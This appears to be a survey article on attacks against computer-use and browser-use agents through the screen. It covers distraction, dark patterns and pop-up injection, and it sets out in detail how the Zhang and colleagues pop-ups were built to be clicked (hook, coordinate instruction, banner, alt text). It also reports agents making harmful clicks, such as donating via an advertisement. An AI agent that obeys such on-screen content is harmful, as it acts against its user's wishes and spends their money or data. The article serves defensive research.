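# Attacks on computer-use agents through the graphical interface: distraction, pop-up injection and misdirected clicks

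## How computer-use agents see and click, and what an attacker can change

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software by reading the screen and issuing clicks and keystrokes. The user states a task in ordinary language, such as moving figures from an email into a spreadsheet, and the agent works through the windows and menus to do it. A browser-use agent works only inside a web browser. Many researchers test computer-use agents in *OSWorld* (2024), a set of tasks on real operating systems. The agent receives a picture of the desktop and answers with commands such as click(x, y).

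This design is attractive because it works with programs that have no API, but its weakness is that the screen can mix content from many sources. One screenshot can include the user's own document, an advertiser's banner and a stranger's email. The survey *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes such environments as "mixed-trust by default". Anyone who controls part of the screen can try to divert the agent from the user's goal, often without altering the model.

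### One turn of the loop

The model in a computer-use agent has no direct access to the computer. When a user asks the agent to save an open document, a program around the model, called the runtime, takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the request. The model uses the screenshot to decide what to do next and chooses an element, here the Save button. It then converts "the Save button" into a location to click, which researchers call grounding. The runtime receives a command such as click(450, 320), passes it to the operating system as a mouse click and takes a new screenshot. The cycle repeats until the model returns text instead of an action or the runtime reaches its turn limit.

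Anthropic's *Computer use tool* developer guide for Claude, Google's *Computer use* guide for Gemini and OpenAI's equivalent describe this loop with small differences. Gemini 3 models, for instance, return a stated reason with each action. The model usually chooses an element and grounds it in a single reply, so an observer cannot watch the two steps separately. The distinction still matters because an attack can disrupt one step and leave the others intact.

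The agent does not take a new screenshot after every click. Anthropic and OpenAI both let the model return several actions together, such as a click into a search box followed by typed text, all planned from the same screenshot. Anthropic tells developers to run these actions in order and stop at the first failure, but in its sample code a step fails only when the software raises an error. A click on the wrong button raises no error, so the text is then typed wherever the keyboard focus is. OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model write short scripts instead of single clicks, so that one call can contain loops and conditions. Both companies advise taking a new screenshot after a short group of actions, and Anthropic adds that Claude sometimes proceeds without checking that an action succeeded.

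### What the agent reads and how it names a target

A screenshot agent receives only pixels. *SCALECUA* (2026) describes an agent of this type. Such an agent can in principle operate anything that appears on a display, but it must find every target by sight, including tiny icons. Anthropic's guide lists the usual reasons for a missed click: the runtime scaled the coordinates wrongly, the target was very small or blurred by shrinking the image, or a similar-looking element was nearby. Agents can confuse similar elements without an attacker present, but an attacker can also cause this error deliberately by placing a look-alike near the target.

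Other agents read structured text, which may be the web page's tree of elements (the DOM) or the accessibility tree, a list of interface elements that an operating system or browser keeps for assistive software such as screen readers. In Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, every line of that list has a reference. A link labelled "Getting started" might be ref_2, and the model can ask for a click on ref_2 without locating the link in a picture. The reference still works if the layout shifts. Interfaces drawn on a canvas, remote-desktop windows and frames from other websites often have no useful entry in the tree, in which case Claude uses coordinates instead. Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) noted in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* that accessibility information is poorly supported on the desktop and slow to process when several applications are running.

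Set-of-mark agents fall between these designs. They receive a screenshot with numbered tags on the clickable elements, usually with a matching text list, and pick a number. In an example from *SCUBA* (2025), a benchmark built on Salesforce's business software, [0] is a link and [9] is the notifications button. *Windows Agent Arena* (2024) shows several ways for a program to draw the tags, either from the accessibility tree or with image-recognition models that guess from the pixels which regions are clickable. Agents may also receive information from outside the screenshot. *ProSoftArena* (2026), which tests screenshots, trees and tagged screenshots in professional software, also supplies the clipboard contents and the titles of all open windows.

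The attacker's options depend on the format the agent reads. An image's alternative text, which a web page stores for people who cannot see the image, reaches only agents that read the tree. Slightly altered pixels can affect an agent that reads screenshots, but not one that reads only text. Tagging also helps the attacker, because the tagging program numbers a hostile pop-up like any other button, so the attacker doesn't have to tell the agent where to click.

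### Why click(450, 320) means nothing without its screen

A click command gives only a position, so it doesn't show what the click will do, whereas a command to delete a named file states its effect. The position also depends on the coordinate system. Anthropic's models give coordinates in the pixels of the screenshot they received. On a display of 1512 by 982 pixels, the sample code in Anthropic's guide shrinks the screenshot to about 88% of its size, so click(450, 320) must be converted to roughly (511, 364) on the real display. The agent in *SCALECUA* uses a grid of 1000 by 1000, which its runtime stretches over a display of 1280 by 800, so the same command lands at (576, 256).

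Once the position is right, the meaning still comes entirely from what occupies it. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Confused Deputy*, call such actions "semantically opaque": the same click may dismiss an alert or reset an administrator's password, and an access-control rule that inspects only the command cannot tell which. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, put the point formally for browser-use agents. They write Bind(a, s) for the element that action a refers to when the page is in state s. If s_c is the state the agent checked and s_u the state in which its action takes effect, the dangerous case is

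Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u).

Only the action's target has changed. Liu and colleagues' definition is similar, but they compare the element the model identifies as its target with the element at those coordinates on the real display. Their definition covers both misreading an accurate screenshot and correctly reading a forged one.

Element references reduce the problem without removing it. *Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026) explains that Android delivers a tap to whatever component is at the given coordinates, and that the agent does not verify which app the component belongs to. A tap at a stale coordinate therefore nearly always hits something. A stale reference can fail safely. In Playwright, a widely used browser-control library, references are valid only until the page changes, and using one after that returns an error telling the agent to read the page again. With Anthropic's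 browser tool, the developer's application has to report stale references because the company's interface cannot detect them. Even a valid reference doesn't show what a button will do, since the page's owner writes both the label and the code behind it.

### Four positions an attacker can hold

The weakest attacker can only supply content that other people's software will display. Zhang and colleagues mention buying an advertising slot and emailing a clickable image. *Mind the Web* (2025) demonstrates an attack through a comment submitted to a city-guide website, and *GhostEI-Bench* (2025), a test of phone agents, describes notifications, pop-ups and advertisements as constantly intruding on an agent's decisions. Such an attacker usually controls one rectangle of the screen and cannot alter the rest. However, Zhang and colleagues also consider cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an outsider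 run code inside someone else's page. An attacker who finds such a flaw has most of the page owner's powers.

The owner of a page controls its text, layout, scripts and timing. Jiang and colleagues assume an attacker who has this control but cannot tamper with the agent, its instructions or the user's computer, and who must keep the page working normally for human visitors. A content supplier can sometimes gain the same control, since an agent that clicks an advertisement may arrive at a page the advertiser owns.

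An app or program on the same device can act outside the browser, but how much it can do depends on the device. Qian and colleagues study an Android app with no dangerous permissions, which can do little more than draw its own window and bring another app to the front. Android's sandbox would normally keep it from sending messages or making purchases in other apps, but an agent that taps on its behalf can do these things for it. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) assumes a much stronger attacker, who can run any code in the user's desktop session with the user's privileges. An attacker with that much access can usually read or delete the user's files directly, and so gains less from misdirecting an agent on a desktop than on a phone.

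The strongest attacker controls the runtime, a program between the screen and the model. Liu and colleagues point out that the runtime both supplies the screenshots and carries out the clicks. A poisoned software component or a malicious tool could take it over. Such an attacker could issue clicks directly, but forging the screenshot helps hide the attack, because the model's stated reasoning fits the click it requested and the result looks like an ordinary misclick of the kind agents already make.

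An attacker's position doesn't determine what the attacker knows, and studies vary on both. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues let the attacker know the user's request, the exact location of the pop-up and the design of the agent. An advertiser would rarely know the request. Qian and colleagues treat the agent as a black box, so the attacker can't access its internals, but they let the attacker practise beforehand on a similar phone to learn where buttons sit and how long the agent takes to respond. A high success rate from a weak position can therefore depend on generous assumptions about what the attacker knows.

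### Where in the loop a diversion acts

Chen and colleagues divide an agent into perception, decision and execution. A slightly finer division suits attacks through the interface:

| Stage corrupted | What goes wrong | Typical diversion | Weakest position that can suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | The agent pursues something on the screen unrelated to the task | Clutter, offers, notifications | Content supplier, or nobody with bad intent |
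| Instruction-following | The agent treats text on the screen as an order from the user | Pop-ups and images that carry commands | Content supplier |
| Grounding | The agent has the right aim and picks the wrong place | Decoy icons, altered pixels, forged screenshots | Content supplier for a decoy; the runtime for a forged screenshot |
| Link between decision and execution | Aim and place were right, and another element receives the click | Screens that change after the screenshot, transparent overlays | Page owner, or a late-loading advertisement |

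Which defences can work depends on the stage at which an attack acts. An instruction to ignore suspicious text may help a model that is about to obey a pop-up, but it does nothing when the model has reasoned correctly and the screen changes in the seconds before the click. Qian and colleagues distinguish sharply between attacks that corrupt the agent's decision and attacks that misdirect the execution of a sound one. They place transparent overlays in the first group because, they argue, these deceive the victim visually. The table places them in the second because the agent has correctly identified the visible button, but its click lands on the overlay.

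*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) classifies attacks on graphical agents differently, tracing them to two weaknesses. The agent's input has no provenance, meaning no record of who put what on the screen, and the binding between interface and action is weak. The survey files hostile pop-ups under weak binding, although missing provenance also helps them succeed. Real attacks can also span categories. For example, a fake dialog may first catch the agent's attention and then give it an order. Chen and colleagues caution that a failure may not begin where it becomes visible. A wrong click at run time may result from weak grounding training or from overly broad permissions set at installation.

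### Counting a successful attack

An attack success rate is the share of trials in which an attack works, but studies define both "trial" and "works" differently. Zhang and colleagues count how often the agent clicked a pop-up, as a share of the steps at which one was on the screen. Suppose a pop-up is present on 8 steps of a task, the agent clicks it on 6, and no further harm follows. The per-step rate is 75%. The per-task rate is 100%, because the agent clicked at least once, and the rate of completed harm is 0%. If there is a second task, also with 8 exposed steps, in which the agent never clicks, the per-step rate falls to 6/16, or 37.5%, the per-task rate falls to 50%, and the rate of completed harm stays at zero.

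The 86% average that Zhang and colleagues report for pop-ups is measured per step. Their test software discarded every click on a pop-up, so no download or redirection could follow, and the agent could click again. An agent that kept clicking until it reached the 15-step limit on desktop tasks therefore counts for more in the average than one that clicked once and finished early. They also report how many tasks the agents still completed under attack, but warn that this figure understates the danger, since an agent would find it harder to recover from a real redirection than from an ignored click.

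Xu measures separately whether a click lands in the attacker's zone and whether it has the effect the attacker wanted. Both measures can still miss damage. In one experiment, a fake security dialog appeared in the middle of the screen, and in most trials the agent reported that it could not proceed and did not click. The attack and the user's task both had a 0% success rate.

The number of runs also affects the reported rate. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) counts a task as attempted if the agent goes ahead without an explicit refusal in at least one of three runs. An agent that goes ahead half the time, independently in each run, would score 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. This measure records willingness to proceed, not harm done. *MobileProbe* (2026), a study of phone agents, instead uses an ordinal scale to grade how far the agent's behaviour after the attack serves the attacker's aim. The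 scale captures partial success, but its grades cannot be compared directly with percentages from other studies.

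## Distraction by ordinary content and by deceptive design

A computer-use agent is distracted when it acts on irrelevant screen content, such as a coupon, newsletter box or chat message, instead of pursuing the user's goal. Distraction can be intended, but it can also happen when nobody is attacking the agent. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied it in *Caution for the Environment*, assuming an honest user, an honest agent and a page that is cluttered but not malicious.

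### Useful content, distracting content

Ma and colleagues divide the screen at step t into useful content, which the agent needs for the goal, and distracting content, which is irrelevant to the goal and may suggest another one:

s_t = ({c_t^use}, {c_t^dist})

They also label the possible actions on each screen in advance. A gold action serves the user's goal, a distracted action follows the irrelevant content, and an invalid action is one that the screen does not offer. For example, a user wants to browse a shop, but a box advertising a phone covers the page. Clicking the cross to close the box is gold, clicking "Add to Cart" is distracted, and clicking a menu behind the box is invalid until the box is closed. A model that mostly chooses invalid actions will rarely choose distracted ones, so a low distraction rate can simply mean that the model is weak.

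The test set has 1,198 simulated screens. On 662, a pop-up box with an advertisement, alert or questionnaire covers a shop's home page. Another 250 show real Google search results with one invented result among them, and 176 show real product recommendations with one invented product. The last 110 show a Discord chat window in which messages from other accounts explain how to do something the user did not ask for. GPT-4 wrote the goals and most of the distractions. Ten models each named one next action per screen, so the rates are per screen and do not measure whether an agent would recover on its next turn.

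Every model followed distractions on some screens. With a direct prompt, GPT-4o did so in 9.1% of cases on average and chose a gold action in 74.3%. GLM-4v had the highest average distraction rate, 28.4%. SeeClick, a small model trained for clicking on interfaces, had the lowest, 6.8%, but almost half its answers were invalid. These averages weight all four screen types equally, although there are six times as many pop-up screens as chat screens. GPT-4o's distraction rate was 2.4% on search pages, 6.5% on pop-ups, 8.0% on recommendations and 19.1% on chats.

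### Does a clearer view of the screen help?

Ma and colleagues then made the screen easier to read. In one variant the model first listed the clickable elements it could see and then chose an action, which they call a chain-of-thought prompt. In another they gave the model the complete list of available actions. On the pop-up screens the results, in per cent, were:

| Model | Prompt | Gold | Distracted | Invalid |
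|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Direct | 86.6 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| | Step by step | 38.3 | 16.1 | 45.6 |
| | Actions listed | 73.0 | 26.0 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4V | Direct | 67.4 | 6.6 | 26.0 |
| | Step by step | 13.4 | 12.5 | 74.1 |
| | Actions listed | 83.3 | 16.3 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Direct | 77.3 | 11.9 | 10.8 |
| | Step by step | 42.6 | 17.0 | 40.3 |
| | Actions listed | 77.9 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
| SeeClick | Direct | 6.6 | 2.2 | 91.2 |
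| | Actions listed | 78.3 | 12.4 | 9.3 |

The step-by-step prompt did badly because GPT-4o and GPT-4V listed icons that were visible beside the pop-up, then tried to click them without closing it.

Ma and colleagues conclude that listing the available actions does not eliminate distraction and sometimes makes it worse. This holds for GPT-4o, whose correct answers fell by 13.6 points from the direct prompt while its distracted answers quadrupled. The published table shows a 34.7-point rise in correct answers because it uses the step-by-step prompt as the baseline. The list helped GPT-4V overall, as invalid answers fell by about 25 points, while correct answers rose by 16 points and distracted ones by 10. For Claude, nearly all of the additional valid answers were distracted ones. SeeClick benefited most, with distracted answers falling from about a quarter of its valid answers to about a seventh.

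Results on the other screens are just as mixed. Listing the actions on search pages cut GLM-4v's distraction rate from 36.4% to 3.2% but raised GPT-4o's from 2.4% to 15.2%. On chats, the list raised GPT-4o's rate of correct answers from 24.5% to 67.3%, but also raised its distraction rate from 19.1% to 30.0%. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of perception, because the list also turns the task into a multiple-choice question and moves information from the picture into text. The results suggest that a clearer view makes more actions possible, good and bad, and that the model still has to choose the right one.

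These figures are for 2024 models. The later benchmarks discussed below test newer models on different pages, so they cannot show how much these rates have changed.

Ma and colleagues also tested deliberate manipulation. Using eight goals, they reworded the pop-up's buttons as an attacker who knows the user's goal might. An accept button worded to fit both the user's goal and the unwanted offer raised GPT-4o's distraction rate from 5.0% to 39.5%. A reject button in emotionally loaded language raised it to 33.3%. Ordinary apps also use emotionally loaded language on people, for example to discourage them from uninstalling.

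### When the site's owner gains

A deceptive design, or dark pattern, is an interface built to steer people towards choices that serve its owner. *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon* (2026) distinguishes it from bad design by whether the designer intended to exploit users. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 review by the US Federal Trade Commission and consumer-protection agencies abroad, which found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76% of the websites and apps examined. An agent that shops or books for its user will therefore meet such designs routinely, even if the designers don't know that agents exist. Pop-ups written for agents, by contrast, require an attacker who has prepared for them.

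For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 mock websites, each with one dark pattern and one realistic task, such as buying a product or subscribing to a creator. They tested six agents. Four combined a general model (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 or Gemini 2.0 Flash) with Browser Use, a framework that lets a model operate a browser. The other two, OpenAI's Operator and Claude's computer-use agent, were commercial products built for that purpose. All six could stop if they were stuck.

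None of the agents gave in to pressure from urgency messages, scarcity claims, social proof or guilt-inducing wording, but they did worse where avoiding harm took an extra step. All four Browser Use agents left a pre-ticked data-sharing box ticked and disclosed information they could have withheld. Operator avoided 11 of the 16 deceptive patterns and stopped to ask the user on the other five. Claude's computer-use agent stopped to ask on four and fell for two.

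Avoiding a pattern had little to do with recognising it. No agent's written reasoning identified more than six of the 16 designs as manipulative. GPT-4o avoided an emotionally worded offer by choosing the first item at a reasonable price, without mentioning the wording. Conversely, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 both mentioned the ticked box in their reasoning but left it ticked, and Claude 3.7 mentioned a duplicate item in the cart before checking out with it. Tang and colleagues attribute this to agents putting task completion first. They also warn that the written reasoning may be a justification after the fact, and Operator gave its reasons only when asked afterwards.

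Ersoy and colleagues tested agents on TrickyArena, their set of four mock sites (a shop, a news site, a streaming service and a health portal) with 14 dark patterns that researchers can switch on or off. They ran six agents, all using GPT-4o, three times on each of 88 combinations of a task and a single dark pattern. On average, the agents fell for the pattern in 41% of runs, with rates from 12.1% for Agent-E to 72.3% for Skyvern.

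An agent that resisted individual patterns could still fail when it met several at once. Browser Use, sent to fetch the first sentence of a news article, ignored a political donation advertisement when that was the only pattern on the site, but clicked "donate now" when three obstructive dialogs were added. It worked from the page's code, without screenshots, and could operate elements behind a dialog without closing it. Ersoy and colleagues suggest that it had either lost track of the open dialogs or received so much dialog code that this crowded out the task.

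### Are stronger agents easier to deceive?

Ersoy and colleagues found that the agents best at completing tasks were also the most susceptible to deceptive patterns. One explanation is that an agent that cannot reach the checkout cannot pay for a warranty hidden in its cart. In 66.3% of its runs, Agent-E avoided the pattern but failed the task. The researchers watched 50 recordings of such runs by the weaker agents. In most, the agent stalled at an obstacle or failed before the pattern could take effect, and it rarely avoided the pattern on purpose.

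Counting only completed tasks removes those runs. The published percentages imply that Browser Use fell for the pattern in 77% of its completed tasks and Agent-E in 28%. The ratio between them falls from nearly six to one to less than three to one. Even this comparison does not show that competence itself makes an agent more susceptible, because weak agents may complete mainly the easier tasks.

The same difficulty affects a stronger claim in *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025), that larger models and longer reasoning make dark patterns more effective. The benchmark has 600 generated tasks and 100 tasks on archived copies of real websites. Across four sizes of the open model Qwen2.5-VL, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, the rate at which dark patterns worked rose from 38.5% to 73.7%. Task success also rose, from 11.7% to 38.6%, so part of the first increase may come from small models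 getting stuck. When Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning budget was raised from 256 to 16,384 tokens, the rate at which dark patterns worked rose from 37.6% to 71.2%. OpenAI's o3 showed no such trend across reasoning settings.

One example from the Gemini runs supports their explanation that longer reasoning gives the manipulation more opportunity to affect the decision. Gemini was asked to buy the best air fryer, and a pop-up urged the buyer to secure model B before it disappeared. With little reasoning, Gemini closed the pop-up as marketing and bought another model. With more reasoning, it also closed the pop-up, but later treated the slogan as a possible sign of quality and bought B.

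A low deception rate can be misleading when an agent completes few tasks. Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Click That*, benchmarked small models on 200 tasks drawn from 1,407 annotated web pages. Qwen3-VL-4B was deceived, meaning it clicked a deceptive target or followed a deceptive instruction, in only 2% of tasks, but it completed only 6.5%. GLM-4.6V-Flash was deceived in 4% and completed 9.5%. UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 43.5% and was deceived in 23.5%, still far below the rate of over 70% that the paper's introduction gives for leading agents. The paper's step counts are also puzzling, because the stated limit is three steps per task but the reported averages without a defence range from 16 to 29.

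### Warnings and click checkers

Agents still fall for dark patterns after being warned about them, which suggests that lack of knowledge is not the only cause. Ersoy and colleagues tried warnings of increasing detail in two scenarios. With the most detailed warning, which named the pattern and explained how to avoid it, agents fell for it in 43% of cases, about a third less often than without a warning. Cuvin and colleagues reduced the effect of dark patterns by 12% on average by giving agents definitions and examples, and by 28.6% by having a second model examine each page and point out the deceptive element. The second model helped most with urgency and social proof, and less where the agent had to take several steps to get around the design. In the remaining failures, the agent often had the warning but misjudged how to act on it.

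Zhang, Hua and colleagues trained a checker to review an agent's clicks before they are executed. It receives the screenshot, the task and the proposed coordinates, and classifies the click as legitimate, ineffective or deceptive. During training, the penalty for approving a deceptive click was ten times the base penalty for blocking a legitimate one. With the better of two checkers, all three agents completed between 58% and 63.5% of tasks and were deceived in at most 1.5%. For Qwen3-VL-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, much of the benefit probably comes from catching ordinary misses, since their success rates rose by more than 50 percentage points although deception had affected at most 4% of their tasks. The checker was also trained on examples from the same benchmark, so the results are weak evidence of how well it would work on unfamiliar sites.

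Training a model to put the user's words first had narrower effects. Ma and colleagues tagged the user's goal with a special marker and trained a small Llama model to answer only tagged requests. Distraction fell from 61.8% to 53.6% on chat screens but rose slightly on pop-ups, from 54.3% to 55.7%. They suspect the tag didn't help with pop-ups because closing a pop-up box has little obvious connection to the user's goal.

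### Agents and people on the same pages

Whether agents are worse than people depends on the study. Three of them tested both:

| Study | Pages | How often agents fell for the design | How often people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 16 mock sites, one pattern each | Operator on 0 of 16, Claude's computer-use agent on 2 of 16 | 28%, averaged over the 16 patterns (22 people) |
| Guo and colleagues, in *SusBench* | 55 live websites with inserted patterns | More than half the time for three covert patterns, under 15% for four overt ones | In the same ranges (29 people) |
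| Cuvin and colleagues | 600 generated tasks, 100 on archived sites | 60–79% on generated tasks, 55–71% on archived ones | 31% and 33% (200 people) |

Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025), in *SusBench*, used a browser extension to insert deceptive design patterns into real shopping, food and travel sites while people and agents used the sites. Most participants did not notice that the researchers had added anything. People and the five agents tested were both susceptible to preselected options, trick wording and hidden information. Both usually resisted guilt-inducing wording, fake social proof, forced actions and misleading visual emphasis.

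The larger gap that Cuvin and colleagues found between people and agents comes mostly from two categories of deceptive design. Social proof, such as claims about how many people are viewing an item, worked on people 17.7% of the time and on agents 60% to 94% of the time. Obstruction, which puts barriers in the way of the choice the user wants, worked in 44% of human attempts and at least 85.7% of agent attempts. Sneaking, which adds charges or items without consent, worked at similar rates on people (54.5%), GPT-5 (62.5%) and o3 (50%). The overall gap persists on the archived sites, so artificial pages cannot explain all of it.

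Social proof worked on agents much more often in Cuvin and colleagues' tests than in the other two studies, where it almost never worked. Differences in the tasks may explain part of this gap. An agent told to "buy the best air fryer" has to choose a product, and with no other information it may reasonably treat popularity as evidence. When the task names the product, a popularity claim can influence little. Older models do not explain the higher rates, because Cuvin and colleagues' tests included GPT-5, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, all released in 2025.

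People and agents also fail for different reasons. The human participants in Tang and colleagues' study skimmed for anything that stood out and accepted forced registration because other sites require it. They were better than the agents at repairing visible mistakes. When a site added an unrequested item to the cart, 70% of people removed it, while all four Browser Use agents failed that test.

### What happened when people supervised

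Tang and colleagues also tested human supervision. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator doing the other eight. They let the video run if they approved of what the agent was doing and skipped it if they objected. Averaged over the patterns, avoidance rose from 72% when people worked alone to about 85% when they supervised. The largest gain was on the pre-ticked box, from 33.3% to 80%.

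The paper reports that supervision helped on 14 of the 16 tasks, but its own table shows ten improvements, four ties at 100% and two declines. Avoidance of forced registration dropped from 40% to 25%, and avoidance of social proof from 100% to 90.9%. Most of these figures are based on only ten to twelve people, so a difference of one or two people can produce such a decline. Some of the gains came from participants who avoided the trap by ending the task unfinished when Operator did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them.

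Supervisors did worst on the five patterns where Operator, working alone, had stopped to ask a question: forced registration, hidden information, forced disclosure, trick questions and bad defaults. Their avoidance rates on these patterns ranged from 25% to 82%, compared with more than 90% on all the others. In the first part of their study, Tang and colleagues coded Operator's questions as a way of ending the task, separately from successful avoidance. The second part shows that asking is only a partial safeguard, because the same design can mislead the person who answers. The recordings may have made this worse, because approving took no effort.

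Supervising the agent also narrowed people's attention. Participants said they had noticed no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they supervised and 59% of those they did alone. Several looked only at the item Operator had selected and missed the tricks around the others. Thirteen had to guess why the agent acted as it did, and eight described switching back and forth between its written plan and the page. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend, but did not test, approval requests that show what the agent inspected and which options it considered.

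### Cookie banners, ticked boxes and sponsored results

All of these rates depend on a judgement about what counts as being misled. Cuvin and colleagues define a dark pattern by the designer's intent to deceive, but score the outcome against the user's wishes, "whether stated or implied". Three common cases show how judging by intent, effect or instructions can give different answers.

TrickyArena's cookie banner has a prominent blue button to accept everything and hides the option to reject behind several clicks. An agent that accepts counts as deceived, even though the user asked only for a water bottle. The effect alone cannot justify that verdict, because an agent that pressed "accept" on a plain banner with two equal buttons would let the site collect the same data, and nobody would call that an attack. The lopsided layout is good evidence of intent, and such layouts work on people.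 Guo and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing the opt-out button raised consent by more than 20 percentage points. But the user's wishes are still unknown, and Ersoy and colleagues themselves note that some people accept certain cookies because the site then works better. If the user had given a standing instruction to refuse optional cookies, accepting them would clearly go against the user's wishes.

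The pre-ticked box is more clearly deception than distraction. If a shop adds a vase to an order for flowers, the agent can press the correct checkout button and still pay for the vase because it failed to remove it. A method that counts only clicks on deceptive elements would miss this error. A pre-ticked box is weak evidence of deception on its own, since every order form needs some default. Preselecting the cheapest delivery saves the user time, but preselecting premium delivery takes money the user never agreed to spend.

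Cuvin and colleagues exclude advertising from dark patterns because law and convention forbid it to deceive. Guo and colleagues include a button that invites the user to start building a pizza, even though it is labeled "Sponsored", because it is made to look like part of the ordering process. Whether a sponsored result has diverted an agent depends mostly on the user's instructions. If the user wants the cheapest water bottle and the sponsored one is the cheapest, clicking it serves the user. An agent that donates to a political campaign while fetching a news article has been diverted, even if the advertisement was honest.

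Whether an agent has been diverted therefore depends on the user's instructions, including what they plainly imply, and how much the diversion matters depends on its effect. A diversion is an attack only if someone deliberately arranged the screen to cause it. By that standard, the hidden vase is an attack on the customer, whether a person or an agent is shopping, but an honest sponsored link is not.

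A designer's intent is hard to establish from a screenshot, but researchers can measure a design's effect without knowing the intent. *DECEPTICON* tested the same agents on its generated tasks with and without the dark pattern. Without it, they completed at least 98.7% of the tasks and never produced the unwanted outcome, so the pattern itself caused the failures. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) makes a similar comparison, replacing a clear chart with a misleading one while keeping the task and the available actions fixed. A defence can likewise check an agent's action against the user's request without knowing why the designer put a button there.

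## Pop-ups written to be clicked

In pop-up injection, an attacker places a clickable element on the screen with text meant to make the agent click it, whereas dark patterns are made for people. Zhang and colleagues studied pop-up injection in 2024, and later papers still quote the 86% average success rate they reported.

The pop-ups look crude, and Zhang and colleagues assume that an experienced user would recognise and ignore them, although they did not test people. In their view, the attack still matters because an agent may be working with nobody watching. An agent should be able to finish any task that a person could finish with the pop-up on the screen.

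### The four parts of a pop-up

The attention hook is a short phrase that links the pop-up to the user's task. By default, GPT-4o condensed the user's actual request into a button name of fewer than five words. For example, a request to change the username of a Chrome profile became a headline about updating the username.

An instruction below the hook tells the agent where to click. On OSWorld, it gave the coordinates of the pop-up's centre. On VisualWebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, it gave the number that the tagging program had assigned to the pop-up. In both cases, the agent could copy the target from the text without having to find the pop-up on the screen.

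The information banner is a strip along the bottom that suggests what the pop-up is for. The default banner was "OK", which made the whole image resemble a button. The text descriptor is the image's alternative text. It repeated the hook and the instruction so that agents that read the accessibility tree would receive them.

The pop-up did not block anything, so the agent could ignore it and carry on, unlike with the boxes that Ma and colleagues used. The test software looked for the largest rectangle on the screen that contained no known elements or text, and placed the pop-up somewhere inside it. It added a pop-up at every step where it found a space more than 100 pixels high and wide, so most agents met new pop-ups repeatedly during one task.

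### How the average reaches 86%

Zhang and colleagues tested five models on relatively easy tasks, 50 from OSWorld with a limit of 15 steps and 72 from VisualWebArena with a limit of 30. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They ran each model as both a screenshot agent and a set-of-mark agent on OSWorld, but only as a set-of-mark agent on VisualWebArena.

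Averaged over the five models, the per-step attack success rate was 93.0% for screenshot agents on OSWorld, 92.4% for set-of-mark agents on OSWorld and 73.1% on VisualWebArena. The mean of these three figures is 86%, but this counts OSWorld twice. Weighting the two benchmarks equally would give 83%. Individual results ranged from 62.1% for GPT-4o on VisualWebArena to 100% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet working from screenshots.

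The abstract also reports that the attack lowered task success by a relative 47%. Averaged over the same three settings, success fell from 34.7% to 18.5% of tasks. Most of the loss occurred on OSWorld, where the average fell from 25.4% to 4.8%, compared with a drop from 53.3% to 45.8% on VisualWebArena. More than half of the VisualWebArena tasks take five steps or fewer, so an agent could click the pop-up several times and still have enough steps left. OSWorld tasks need more exploration, and in at least 80% of them the attacked agent reached the step limit.

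Clicking the pop-ups had no effect, but one variant of the experiment suggests that clicks with real consequences might do more harm. When the instruction named a random numbered element instead of the pop-up, GPT-4o rarely clicked the pop-up, but its success rate on VisualWebArena fell to 34.7%, compared with 45.8% under the default attack. The random numbers belonged to working links and buttons, and the agent had trouble getting back after clicking them. *Prismata* (2026), which presents a defence for web agents, adapts the pop-ups so that a click is meant to send the agent to a malicious website.

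### What the attacker has to know

To see which parts of this well-informed attack mattered, Zhang and colleagues changed one part of the pop-up at a time, using GPT-4 Turbo on OSWorld and GPT-4o on VisualWebArena. The table shows the share of exposed steps, in per cent, at which the agent clicked:

| Pop-up | OSWorld, screenshots | OSWorld, set-of-mark | VisualWebArena, set-of-mark |
|---|---|---|---|
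| Default | 93.3 | 91.8 | 62.1 |
| Hook guesses the request | 53.9 | 34.4 | 8.0 |
| Hook is a virus alert | 90.0 | 58.3 | 1.1 |
| Instruction says only to click "here" | 11.3 | 72.8 | 58.4 |
| Instruction gives a random target | 11.8 | 13.7 | 4.1 |
| Banner reads "ADVERTISEMENT" | 66.5 | 77.9 | above 55 |
| Text descriptor is empty | not applicable | 68.1 | 42.9 |
| Half the size | 87.4 | 90.1 | 60.0 |
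| Blank | 2.4 | 3.7 | 0.0 |

Knowing the user's request helps an attacker most on the web. To guess the request, GPT-4o read the accessibility tree of the current screen and proposed what the user might want. Pop-ups based on these guesses still worked on about a third of exposed steps across the three settings, but on only 8.0% of those in VisualWebArena, perhaps because a single web page can serve many purposes. Zhang and colleagues expect that an attacker with the user's profile or browsing history would guess better, but they did not test this.

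An attacker can use the virus alert without knowing the user's request. It worked almost as well as the default pop-up on screenshot agents, which tended to deal with the supposed virus before returning to the task. It worked far less well on set-of-mark agents, which also received the alert as text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that safety training on text made these agents more cautious.

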